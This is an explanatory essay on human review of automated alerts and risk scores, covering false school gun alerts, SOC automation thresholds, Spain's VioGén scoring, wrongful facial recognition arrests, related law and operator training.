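A 16-year-old student who had been eating crisps was waiting outside the school with three friends after football practice. The district's weapon-detection software, made by Omnilert, flagged an image of him as a possible gunman. According to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image, thought it closely resembled a gun, and forwarded it to the district within seconds, with a short video. The times below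 come from Baltimore County Public Schools, and the number of recipients comes from the state's Inspector General for Education.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The alert goes to 15 people, five in the school system and 10 in the county police |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a member of the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
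| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed guns at the student and handcuffed and searched him. They found the crisp packet. Three people had reviewed the alert and correctly rejected it within two minutes, but the police still arrived 17 minutes later.

According to the Baltimore Banner's account of the inspector general's report, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

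District staff told investigators that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live. The inspector general could not verify this because the district provided no attendance logs, and found that nobody had received individual training. *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a UA.News summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that the principal had no training on Omnilert.

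According to the same summary, the principal's message to the school's police officer mentioned that the object might not be a weapon, but the officers who arrived six minutes later were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. Doubt expressed in a text message can easily be lost when someone repeats the message by phone, so the alert should include an "unconfirmed" field that everyone sees.

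The inspector general found no bias in the software, which had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand and an item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. Omnilert's spokesperson instead mentioned the lighting, the colours of the packet and the way the student held it. The student's grandfather still believes that racial bias played a part, and questioned whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white, which a finding about the software doesn't answer.

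The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and train executive staff and police twice a year. WMAR, a Baltimore television station, also reports the finding that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. The district replied that the report affirmed its own review and that it would adopt the recommendations. The district also said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November and reminded school police officers of the after-hours procedures.

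The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and police officers, and the claims include unreasonable search, false arrest and negligence. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. According to the complaint, as described in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the alert carried a 90% confidence rating, and everyone who had received it was sent an automated notice of its cancellation. More than ten minutes later, the principal allegedly opened the original alert and sent a screenshot of it to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to the police.

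The complaint alleges that officers handcuffed and searched all four teenagers, according to Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that officers detained all four but searched only one. The suit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR's *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. The students want damages and an order barring the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures.

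The district and the police declined to comment on the suit, though the police had earlier called their response appropriate and proportional. Omnilert apologised to the students, pointed out that district staff had cancelled the alert, and told the station that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

### Making a cancellation reach everyone

Omnilert's principle is sound, but on the night of the incident nothing enforced it. Four design rules would have made it harder to act on the cancelled alert.

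Every alert should have one live status, such as "under review", "confirmed" or "cancelled", with the time and the reviewer's name. Every link and notification should lead to that status. Screenshots don't update, so staff should forward a link or an alert number. A police dispatcher can then check the status before sending cars.

A cancellation should be at least as prominent as the alert. At Kenwood, the cancellation was a separate text message that a person studying an enlarged image could miss. The words "Cancelled 7:06 p.m., no weapon" should cover the image and arrive with the same sound as the original alert.

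Notices for information should look different from requests to act. The district says that principals receive alerts only "for awareness", but its spokesperson at first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's police officer. Days later, the spokesperson corrected this, saying that administrators should contact central safety staff directly. A principal looking at a phone image of a possible gunman can hardly be expected to remember a rule that the spokesperson got wrong. The notice should begin with something like "For information: the safety office is reviewing this" and give a number that somebody will answer.

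Finally, the system should send the cancellation to everyone who received the alert and ask each of them to confirm it. Suppose each recipient independently has a 95% chance of noticing the cancellation. If 15 people received the alert, the chance that all of them notice is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. With five recipients, it is 77%. The safety office can then see whom it still has to phone, and sending the alert to fewer people leaves fewer to phone. The cancellation should also go to anyone to whom a recipient forwarded the alert.

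The list could probably be much shorter. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required notifying the police. The students' lawyer says the county gets 12 false alerts a day. If both figures are right, the police need to hear about an alert at most about once every eight days.

These rules also make a mistaken cancellation more dangerous, because everyone would stop responding. Somebody at the school may have seen the person's hands from a window, so the rules must include a way to reopen a cancelled alert. Reopening should require a new fact and put the caller in direct contact with the reviewer. Nobody who sees a gun should have to wait for an alert. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* describes a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025, where Omnilert's software was running but raised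 no alert because the gun was not visible to the cameras it monitored.

### A clarinet and a human reviewer

Lawton Chiles Middle School in Seminole County, Florida, went into lockdown on 9 December 2025 because of a clarinet. The school uses software from ZeroEyes, whose employees review each image before the company alerts anyone. ZeroEyes' *Amos P. Godby High School First in Nation to Deploy Three-Tier Security* (2026) describes the reviewers as specially trained military and police veterans and says alerts can go out 3 to 5 seconds after detection.

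The image showed someone in camouflage holding a long object like a shouldered rifle. According to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), police received a report of a man in the building with a suspected weapon. An officer searched classrooms without finding him. After a closer look at the image, dispatchers told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer found the person among the students hiding in the band room. He was a student dressed as a military character from a Christmas film for a dress-up day, and he did not know that the way he had held his clarinet could trigger an alert.

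ZeroEyes' co-founder, Sam Alaimo, denied that the company had made an error and argued that it was better to send the police than not to. He said school and police chiefs want an alert if there is even a fraction of a doubt. The superintendent also thought the system had worked as intended, according to WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025). A parent quoted there agreed, but complained that the school's letter to families made the alert sound sillier than it was by mentioning the instrument and leaving out the camouflage and tactical vest.

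Critics doubted that the human review added much protection. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that a reviewer who hears from a computer that there is a gun, and that seconds may be critical, will err on the side of calling it a weapon. Amanda Klinger, who works in school safety, warned of alarm fatigue and the danger when armed police arrive at a school looking for a gunman.

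Alaimo's argument applies the cost formula and treats a miss as extremely harmful. If failing to respond to a real gunman is 1,000 times as bad as a false lockdown, a 0.1% chance of a gun justifies the lockdown. But a reviewer using that threshold will approve almost anything that resembles a gun, so the public should not expect the review to prevent many false alerts. ZeroEyes says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. To judge its reviewers, a school would also need to know how many images they rejected and how many of the approved images showed no gun.

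In both incidents, an employee of the supplier approved a false alert within seconds. At Kenwood, a second team, which had a video and about two minutes to review it, then rejected the alert. In Florida, the closer review came after police had begun to respond, but its result still reached the officer. Two incidents can't establish how much a second review helps, but they suggest starting with steps that staff can easily undo. A school could lock its doors and send police towards the building after the first approval, while a second reviewer studies the video and stays in contact with the officers. Even a short lockdown frightens children, but it is much easier to end safely than an encounter at gunpoint. What officers should confirm before they detain anyone is a separate question.

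### Which responses can be automatic in a SOC

Software in a SOC can respond to an alert in under a second, before an analyst reads it. Whether it should do so depends mainly on what happens if the alert is false and how completely staff can undo the action.

| Action | Who should start it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Save log entries and a copy of the computer's memory | Software | It disrupts nobody, and the evidence may soon disappear |
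| Move a suspicious email to quarantine | Software | An analyst can release it within minutes |
| End a login session and ask the user to sign in again | Software | A legitimate user loses perhaps a minute |
| Block an outside address for an hour | Software, except for addresses on a protected list | The block ends by itself |
| Cut an employee's laptop off from the network | Software, if the probability is high enough | An analyst can reconnect it, but the employee can't work in the meantime |
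| Cut off a server that handles payments or controls machinery | A person | The outage may do more damage than the attack |
| Wipe a computer or delete files | A person | Nobody can fully restore what was lost, including evidence |
| Tell customers or a regulator about a breach | A person | Nobody can make the recipients forget it |

The earlier cost formula can be extended to these choices. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, h the harm an attacker does per hour, c the hourly cost of disrupting a harmless computer, and T the number of hours until an analyst reviews the case. Let K be any damage to a harmless computer that the analyst can't undo. If the automatic action stops the attack completely, it is better than waiting when

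p × h × T ≥ (1 − p) × (c × T + K)

For a fully reversible action, K is 0 and T cancels out, which leaves p ≥ c ÷ (c + h). Suppose an attacker does 50 units of harm an hour, and disconnecting a laptop does 1 unit of harm an hour. The software should disconnect the laptop when the probability is about 2% or more. For a payment server whose outage does 200 units of harm an hour, the threshold is 80%.

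Suppose the software wipes the laptop instead, which destroys work worth 100 units, and an analyst would have reviewed the case after half an hour. The threshold rises from 2% to about 80%. Disconnecting the laptop would have stopped the attacker just as well, so there is no reason to wipe it.

An action that is reversible for one computer can still do serious harm at scale. At a SOC with 24,000 alerts a day, software that wrongly disconnected a computer in response to 0.1% of alerts would do so 24 times a day. A faulty update could disconnect every computer in the building within a minute. The response rule should cap the number of automatic disconnections per hour, after which a person must approve each one. An attacker who learns the rule may also trigger it, for example by faking suspicious traffic from a hospital's own systems so that the hospital blocks them.

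Reversing a mistake also depends on somebody noticing it. An employee whose laptop is disconnected by mistake will phone within minutes. Closing an alert is just as easy to reverse, but nobody complains when one is closed by mistake. Automatic closure therefore needs more caution than its reversibility suggests, including the regular checks of closed alerts described earlier.

### Spain's risk levels for domestic violence

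When each risk level is tied to a response, the level strongly influences how a case is handled. Spain's police use one such system, VioGén. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer completes a questionnaire, and VioGén estimates how likely the man is to attack again. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) describes five levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme", and protective measures that range from periodic reports on the case to preventive imprisonment of the aggressor.

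At VioGén's lowest risk levels, officers check discreetly on the woman from time to time, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). At the highest, they give her an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her house. The psychologist in charge of VioGén described its formula to AlgorithmWatch as a simple algorithm that gives more weight to the answers most closely linked to repeat violence. The formula is much simpler than an image classifier, but officers can likewise accept or overrule its output.

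Officers can raise the level if they think the woman is in more danger than the score suggests. They have good reason to consider it, because ambiguous questions and the timing of the questionnaire can make the answers misleading (*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, 2026). Yet AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Spanish officials gave the same figure a decade later in a New York Times investigation, which The Star ran as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

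Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, also reports the 95% figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* and concludes that the police are in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm. According to a summary of its findings in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the level even less often when they feel overworked. Eticas had no access to the system and relied partly on interviews with a sample it acknowledges was unrepresentative.

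Setting a risk level too low can have terrible consequences. The Star reports that at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after an assessment by VioGén. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had been scored at negligible or low risk. Spain's Interior Ministry says that about 8% of women at the negligible level and 14% at the low level reported further harm.

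These figures do not show how often officers should have overruled the system. Accepting 95% of the scores would be reasonable if the 5% that officers changed were the only wrong ones, but nobody has published how the changed cases turned out. The 55 deaths also do not prove that the levels were in the wrong order. If most women are at the two lowest levels, many killings could occur there even though each woman's risk is lower. The version of VioGén examined in 2021 estimated the chance of any new violence, however minor, which is a poor guide to the chance of a killing.

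The ministry's figure of a 14% chance of further harm is high for a level called "low", and an occasional discreet check may be too little protection. The police could strengthen protection at that level without changing any scores. Response rules need this kind of review whenever new data change what a level means.

### Making rejection harder than acceptance

Officers using VioGén can keep the suggested level without doing anything, but raising it takes a deliberate decision and probably creates more work for their station. This may help explain why overworked officers raise it less often. Even a small effort can put people off, which may be partly why the analysts studied by Nyre-Yu and colleagues rarely opened the collapsed menu containing the chart.

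The checkpoint's figures show how a small difference in effort can change decisions. Suppose a screener can send a flagged bag for a search with one key but has to complete a form to clear it. If the form costs the equivalent of e, clearing a bag has an expected cost of p × C_FN + e, and searching becomes the cheaper choice when

p ≥ (C_FP − e) ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Without the form, the threshold is the earlier 1 ÷ 201, or 0.50%, just above the low band's 0.42%. A one-minute form takes a fifth as long as a five-minute search, which lowers the threshold to 0.8 ÷ 201, or 0.40%, so searching the whole low band now looks worthwhile. The form has added as much as 20 hours of searches a day, although neither the bags nor the classifier has changed.

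The effect on real screeners could be much larger, because the calculation assumes that they care about the checkpoint's total costs. When colleagues do the searching, a screener saves a minute by sending them the bag. If requesting a search means calling a supervisor and facing an angry queue, while clearing the bag takes one key, the screener has a reason to dismiss alerts. In both cases, a manager who looks only at how often screeners accept the machine's advice may think they trust or distrust it when they are choosing the easier response.

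The simplest remedy is to make both choices equally easy, with one key for each and the same short list of reasons. "Marked object is a belt buckle" takes a second to select and is more useful to a later reviewer than a hurriedly typed paragraph. If the organisation wants to slow people down, it should add the extra step to the action that would do more harm if wrong. Clearing a high-band bag without a search or wiping a server might need a second person's agreement, but raising a woman's level of protection should be as easy as leaving it unchanged.

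## What must be confirmed before acting against a person

At the checkpoint, a 0.5% chance of a prohibited item justifies a search because a needless search does little harm. Handcuffing the bag's owner needlessly does far more. If a wrongful arrest is as bad as letting a smuggler go, the same formula gives a threshold of 50% for an arrest, which even the high band (30%) does not reach. Searching the bag first solves this problem, because officers who find a knife can act on that instead of the score.

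US law similarly requires more evidence to stop or arrest a person than to screen one. Courts treat airport screening as an administrative search, which needs no suspicion about the individual passenger. An officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop somebody in the street, and probable cause, which takes stronger facts pointing to that person, to make an arrest. Police can't check a face recognition match by opening a bag, as screeners can with a baggage alert, and they have sometimes arrested people on little more than a resemblance.

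### Taking the match out of the file

In a retrospective search, police take an image of a face, called the probe image, from a crime-scene video. Software compares it with a database of photographs and lists the closest candidates. Eurasia Review proposes that police then ask what reliable evidence, apart from the software's suggestion, connects a candidate to the crime. If there is none, police have a lead to investigate but no grounds for an arrest.

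The test should allow evidence that police found by following the lead, as long as that evidence would probably have looked different if the software had picked the wrong person. Phone records that place the candidate's phone at the scene would count, because an innocent lookalike's phone would almost certainly have been somewhere else.

Police usually use live facial recognition to find people they already have grounds to arrest. After an alert, the officer has to confirm that the passer-by is the wanted person, for example from an identity document or fingerprints, and that the warrant is still valid. Under Western Australia's policy, a live alert alone gives officers no grounds to arrest anyone or use other police powers.

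### Why a witness may repeat the machine's mistake

Large databases contain many lookalikes. FACES, a system open to at least 196 law enforcement agencies, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in Florida. Even if software wrongly matched only 1 in 10 million pairs of different people, a search of that database would return about four wrong images. If the search also returned the culprit's photograph, and police had no other way to choose among the five, each candidate would have a 20% chance of being the right one. If the culprit were not in the database, every candidate would be wrong.

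Police often test a suspicion with a photo lineup, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit from several faces. This normally adds information because the witness's memory is independent of the reason police suspected the person. But after a face search, the witness and the software are responding to the same resemblance. The ACLU adds that police choose the other faces in the lineup to resemble the candidate the search returned, not the culprit, so an innocent candidate will usually be the closest match to what the witness remembers.

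The next table shows how much difference this makes, starting from a 20% chance. The percentages in the middle columns are invented.

| New evidence | How often it occurs with the culprit | How often it occurs with an innocent candidate | Chance that the candidate is the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness picks the candidate, whom police suspected for reasons other than appearance | 60% | 10% | 60% |
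| Witness picks the candidate, whom software chose as a lookalike | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Candidate's phone was at the scene | 60% | 1% | 94% |
| Candidate lives 300 miles away | 1% | 40% | 0.6% |

The lineup raises the chance that the candidate is the right person only from 20% to 27%, even though it looks like strong confirmation. A home address takes a minute to look up and can nearly rule the candidate out.

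A second officer who compares the same two photographs has the same problem as the witness. Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers accepted 21% of the false matches that passed the strictest threshold. A reviewer who already knows the software's answer is also more likely to see a resemblance.

### The Jacksonville arrests

On 2 November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. According to the lawsuit, as described in Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the responding officer used a phone to photograph the security video on a screen instead of copying the file. The suspect's face was grainy, partly in shadow and at an angle. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a facial recognition search with this photo, which returned Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more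 than 300 miles away.

The ACLU alleges that the investigator then showed a photo lineup to a witness who had not seen the crime, and left several facts in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application. The suspect was supposedly a regular at the restaurant, which was hardly possible for someone living that far away. A licence-plate database indicated that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around that date. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to post bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges more than two months later, after his lawyer provided evidence that Dillon had been at work.

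The second case began in April 2025, when a man reported that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car in a Jacksonville car park. Police searched with surveillance footage and found Jalil Richardson, who lived nearly 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. The buyer picked him from a photo lineup. Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him* reports that his timecards show he was at work in North Carolina at the time. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that he spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Richardson says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

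Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports a third wrongful arrest that followed an investigation by the same sheriff's office. The article calls the arrested man, who was 38, "Nick". The case cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge ordered the case expunged, but a police report that should have been removed remained.

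Dillon was reportedly a "93% match", and Richardson's wife says an officer described her husband as an "85%" match. These figures are similarity scores, and nobody had checked how often a candidate with such a score, from such a poor image, turned out to be the right person. Anyone who read them as probabilities would have thought both men were very likely guilty.

The sheriff's office said it was wrong to assume that face recognition had been the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest. Sheriff T.K. Waters had earlier said, about Dillon's case, that if anyone offered him a face match as probable cause, he would probably kick them out of his office. But the only other investigative step Reason could identify in Richardson's case was the lineup, which adds little evidence after a face search.

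The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the US after incorrect face matches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the innocent person from a photo lineup. The count includes only errors that became public, so it can't be used to estimate how often a match or a lineup misleads police. But police could have avoided some of these arrests with simple checks. Mike Ricupero, a former New York police commander, describes a checklist for ruling candidates out in Police1's *Your agency has the technology. Can you explain how it’s being used?* It covers where the person was at the time, whether they lived in New York, and whether they were in jail, in hospital or abroad.

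### Detroit's rule and the fall in searches

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false facial recognition match and a lineup, and held him for about 30 hours. Under the 2024 settlement of his lawsuit, they may not base a lineup on a match alone, and a match followed by a lineup identification is not enough to seek an arrest warrant. Detectives must document independent, reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review it. This is close to testing whether the evidence would be enough without the machine's answer. Weaker rules say only that a match can't be the "sole" basis for an arrest, so police could satisfy them by adding a lineup. Indiana also bars arrests based only on a match and a lineup, according to the ACLU.

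Detroit police made 100 face recognition searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Only one of the nine produced a lead. The settlement probably doesn't fully explain the decline, since searches had already fallen from 136 in 2021, and two other people had sued over false matches. One was Porcha Woodruff, whom police arrested when she was eight months pregnant.

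A member of the city's police oversight board welcomed the fall in searches, saying that the technology should be a last resort. That may be right, but the number of searches is not enough to tell, because detectives may have given up searches that would have produced nothing useful or ones that would have solved a robbery. To judge the rule, the city would need to know what happened in similar cases where detectives did not search.

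### Few forces can show that the checks took place

Police in the UK make more than 300,000 retrospective search requests a year. Their inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined these searches in 2026 and calls them a valuable tool when police use them appropriately. But its report, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, found that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they must corroborate a match through further enquiries, and that investigators did not always do so before acting.

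A Home Office survey published at the same time suggests that the misunderstanding is common. A match does not meet the legal requirement for identification evidence, but Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any face recognition training in the past year. The 779 respondents were only 13% of eligible users of the national police database, so the shares among all eligible users could be quite different.

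Police forces are supposed to audit 1% of their face search records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the results for England and Wales:

| What the force had done | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Appointed an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Appointed no auditor | 7 |
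| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 of these 43 forces could show that they had done enough audits. The other 31 may have checked their matches carefully, but neither an inspector nor a wrongly arrested person could confirm that from the audits. The UK's data regulator also found gaps at the Metropolitan Police. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports 18 recommendations on retrospective searches, three of them urgent. The regulator still rated the force's overall controls "reasonable".

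New York has stricter written rules. The police department's policy, *Facial Recognition* (NYPD, 2026), says that a match alone does not justify a stop, an arrest or a search warrant. A trained investigator has to compare the faces, colleagues review the result, and a supervisor gives final approval. The investigator then sends the detective a report with the probe image and a notice that the match is not probable cause.

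The city's inspector general for the police found that these checks were often not documented. According to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*, authorised units failed to document peer reviews, and about 33% of the Intelligence Division's searches in 2024 and 2025 were marked as having had no supervisory review. The 33% does not cover the roughly 26,000 searches made in 2025 by the department's main face recognition unit, which is separate. The inspector general also found the written requirement for supervisory review ambiguous.

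The department's policy states that it has never arrested anyone "solely" because of face recognition, but the ACLU's list includes a wrongful arrest in New York in April 2025. Both can be true, because if police hold a lineup after the search, the match is no longer the sole basis for the arrest.

### What police gain, and why critics distrust human review

The strongest police argument for retrospective facial recognition is speed. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took about 14 days without retrospective searches and typically minutes with them. In one case, officers arrested a man within 48 hours of an attack on a woman he had followed off a bus. Police also use the searches to identify missing people and the dead. A faster search can also protect innocent people if it saves detectives from sending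 a suspect's picture to the whole force or the public.

But the 14 days and the few minutes measure how long it takes to get a name, not to make a sound arrest. HMICFRS found that forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance. According to figures that the former detective Mike Neville gave the New Statesman, software accounted for 2,126 of the 10,431 suspects' images that police in London identified between April 2024 and March 2025, and people identified the rest. Neville is not a neutral source, because he founded a police unit of officers with exceptional memories for faces and still trains such officers. The figures also don't show how many of the 2,126 would have been identified without the software.

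Police respond to concerns about errors by pointing to human review. The Metropolitan Police's lead for face recognition cites strict controls, independent oversight and "robust protections". Neville objects that almost any officer can sign off a match after basic training. He cites the case of Alvi Choudhury, whom police arrested at home in Southampton over a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city Choudhury says he has never visited. According to Big Brother Watch, Choudhury spent nine hours in custody. Neville says Thames Valley Police had about 40 officers trained in face comparison but consulted none of them.

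Better reviewers would presumably catch more false matches, but the cases of Dillon and Richardson also show the value of checking evidence other than the face. Evidence that they were at work could have cleared both men without anyone comparing photographs. Critics are therefore right that human sign-off is a poor safeguard if the reviewer only compares the faces again. Their argument is much weaker against a rule like Detroit's, which requires the reviewer to look for other evidence.

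### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes software that identifies people at a distance as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, and disregard its output. No one may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this two-person rule for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, which could exempt many of the main users. The rule does not cover passport gates that only check whether travellers are who they claim to be, or bag scanners and gun-detection cameras, which do not identify anyone.

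These duties were due to start in August 2026. The amendment passed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as remote face recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of already regulated products. Article 5, which took effect in February 2025, restricts live face recognition by police in public places and forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on its output. From December 2027, Article 26 will also forbid such decisions based solely on the output of retrospective searches.

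The two-reviewer rule may help less than it appears to. If each reviewer wrongly accepted 21% of difficult false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only about 4%. But some lookalikes fool almost everyone, so the true figure would be higher. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers also recognised only 67% of genuine matches, and two such reviewers would both recognise as few as 45%. Trained staff should do better, but the rule could still reject many genuine matches and let through the most convincing lookalikes.

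Older EU law also limits decisions made without human involvement. Article 11 of the directive on police data forbids solely automated decisions that seriously affect someone, unless a law allows them and provides safeguards, including the right to human intervention. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation sets similar limits for companies. In a 2023 case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The ruling concerned the general regulation, so its effect on police scores is unsettled, but a person's token approval may not be enough to show that a decision was not solely automated.

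The court went further for airline passenger data, which authorities compare with databases and risk criteria to look for terrorists and serious criminals. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), it noted that human review had found at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches. It required staff to review each match individually, using clear and objective criteria, and to pass it on only if they find grounds for reasonable suspicion. The reviewer's conclusion takes priority over the automated result. The court also ruled out machine-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human intervention.

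**United Kingdom.** Police need reasonable grounds to suspect a person before arresting them, and the arrest must be necessary. Data protection law, as amended in 2025, restricts significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", and the limits are tighter when those decisions use biometric data. Under the government's surveillance camera code, a human should intervene before face recognition leads to a decision that affects someone. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, found that no comprehensive statute covers police face recognition, and the government plans to introduce one.

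No US federal statute sets specific rules for police face recognition, so the main limits are the constitutional requirements for stops and arrests. The Supreme Court said in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) that probable cause cannot be reduced to a percentage, so even a perfectly calibrated score of 60% would not settle whether an arrest is lawful. Local rules vary. The ACLU lists at least 20 jurisdictions that ban police use, while others restrict it or rely on departmental policy.

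| Law | What the screen has to support | What the record has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for remote biometric identification | Correct interpretation of the output, and a way to reject it | When the system was in use, which database it searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified it |
| EU passenger-data rules | Individual review against objective criteria | Enough for a regulator or court to check that the match and its review were lawful |
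| UK data protection law | A real opportunity for a person to influence the decision | No fixed form for face matches, but police must be able to show that they complied |
| US constitutional law | Nothing specific | A warrant application that does not deliberately or recklessly omit facts that would defeat probable cause |
| New York City's Local Law 55 of 2025 | Nothing specific on uncertainty | Any changes to the probe image, with the original and altered versions |

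None of these laws prescribes how a screen should show uncertainty, whether as a calibrated probability, a range or a particular form of words. A supplier could put "93%" beside a face, explain in the manual that the figure is not a probability, and arguably satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. The Act's minimum list for automatic logs also omits the score, the threshold and the other candidates, all of which a defence lawyer would want.

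A screen can also hide the uncertainty. US immigration authorities have planned an app that lets local police scan the faces of people they stop, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). The app shows the officer either an instruction to "not detain or arrest" or a reference code for getting more information from the immigration agency. An instruction is easier to follow than a score, but an officer who sees only the code cannot tell a close match from a doubtful one.

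For a retrospective search like the one that led police to Dillon, a better notice might read:

> Lead only: this match does not justify a stop or arrest
>
> Poor probe image: face in shadow and at an angle
>
> Similarity score 93 on the supplier's scale. This is not a 93% chance that it is the same person
>
> Before seeking a warrant, record where this person was at the time, and what evidence other than appearance connects them to the crime

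The case system should keep the notice with the probe image, the full candidate list and the detective's answers, including any that point to innocence. If the detective applies for a warrant, all of this should go to the judge.

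## Training operators

A notice that a score of 93 does not mean a 93% chance helps a detective only if they know how to check the lead. Operators in other settings need similar skills. Employers have to test for these skills because people are poor judges of how much a course has taught them.

### Five abilities and how to test them

The pass marks below are illustrative.

| Ability | Exercise at the checkpoint | Pass test |
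|---|---|---|
| Judge the raw evidence | X-ray images without the classifier, with the answer after each one | Finds 48 of 60 prohibited items and flags at most 12 of 120 harmless bags |
| Say what a band means in counts | Sort a day's 309 alerts into real and false, band by band | States that about 6 in 20 high-band alerts are real, and that about one item a day gets no alert |
| Recognise input the system handles badly | Dense, blurred and unfamiliar bags mixed with ordinary ones | Picks out 18 of 20 and chooses the right next step for each |
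| Overrule the system | Bags where the classifier missed an item or marked the wrong object | Finds half of the missed items, and names the marked object before clearing any low-band bag |
| Carry out or cancel the response | A drill with the searcher and supervisor | Everyone stops within a minute of a cancellation |

Screeners mostly overrule the classifier by searching a bag it passed, because the checkpoint's rules require them to search every high-band bag before clearing it. The image test has to include harmless bags to catch false alarms, since a trainee who flagged every bag would find all 60 items.

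Ordinary training covers little beyond the first ability. Chavaillaz and colleagues note that screeners typically practise on a computer without automatic support, although new X-ray machines mark suspicious areas. Screeners may therefore see a wrong alert for the first time at work.

### Threat image projection

Many airports also train screeners during their shifts, with a method called threat image projection:

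1. The system picks a passenger's bag at random and a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb.
2. It merges the two images, adjusting the colour and brightness of the item to suit whatever overlaps it.
3. The screener, who does not know that the item is fictional, clears or flags the bag.
4. A message reveals the fictional item and whether the screener caught it.
5. The screener looks at the bag again without the inserted item, because it could also hold a real one.
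6. The system adds the result to the screener's record.

Threat image projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of real bags, so screeners see threats often enough to keep expecting them. Screeners also learn about misses they would otherwise never discover. At many European airports, screeners who detect too few of these inserted threats must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

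The fictional threat items inserted into X-ray images do not always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 of these images from one airport. They judged 34% unrealistic because the item seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere they thought no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. They found 8% of the images unrealistic when the item was in a bag, compared with 65% when it was among loose things in a tray. Airports could therefore put more of the fictional items in bags, but they should keep some in trays so that screeners still examine the trays.

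Riz à Porta and colleagues did not measure whether the method improves detection, but they argue that it probably does, based on research into rare targets and feedback. If the inserted images look unrealistic, screeners could instead learn to spot the insertions.

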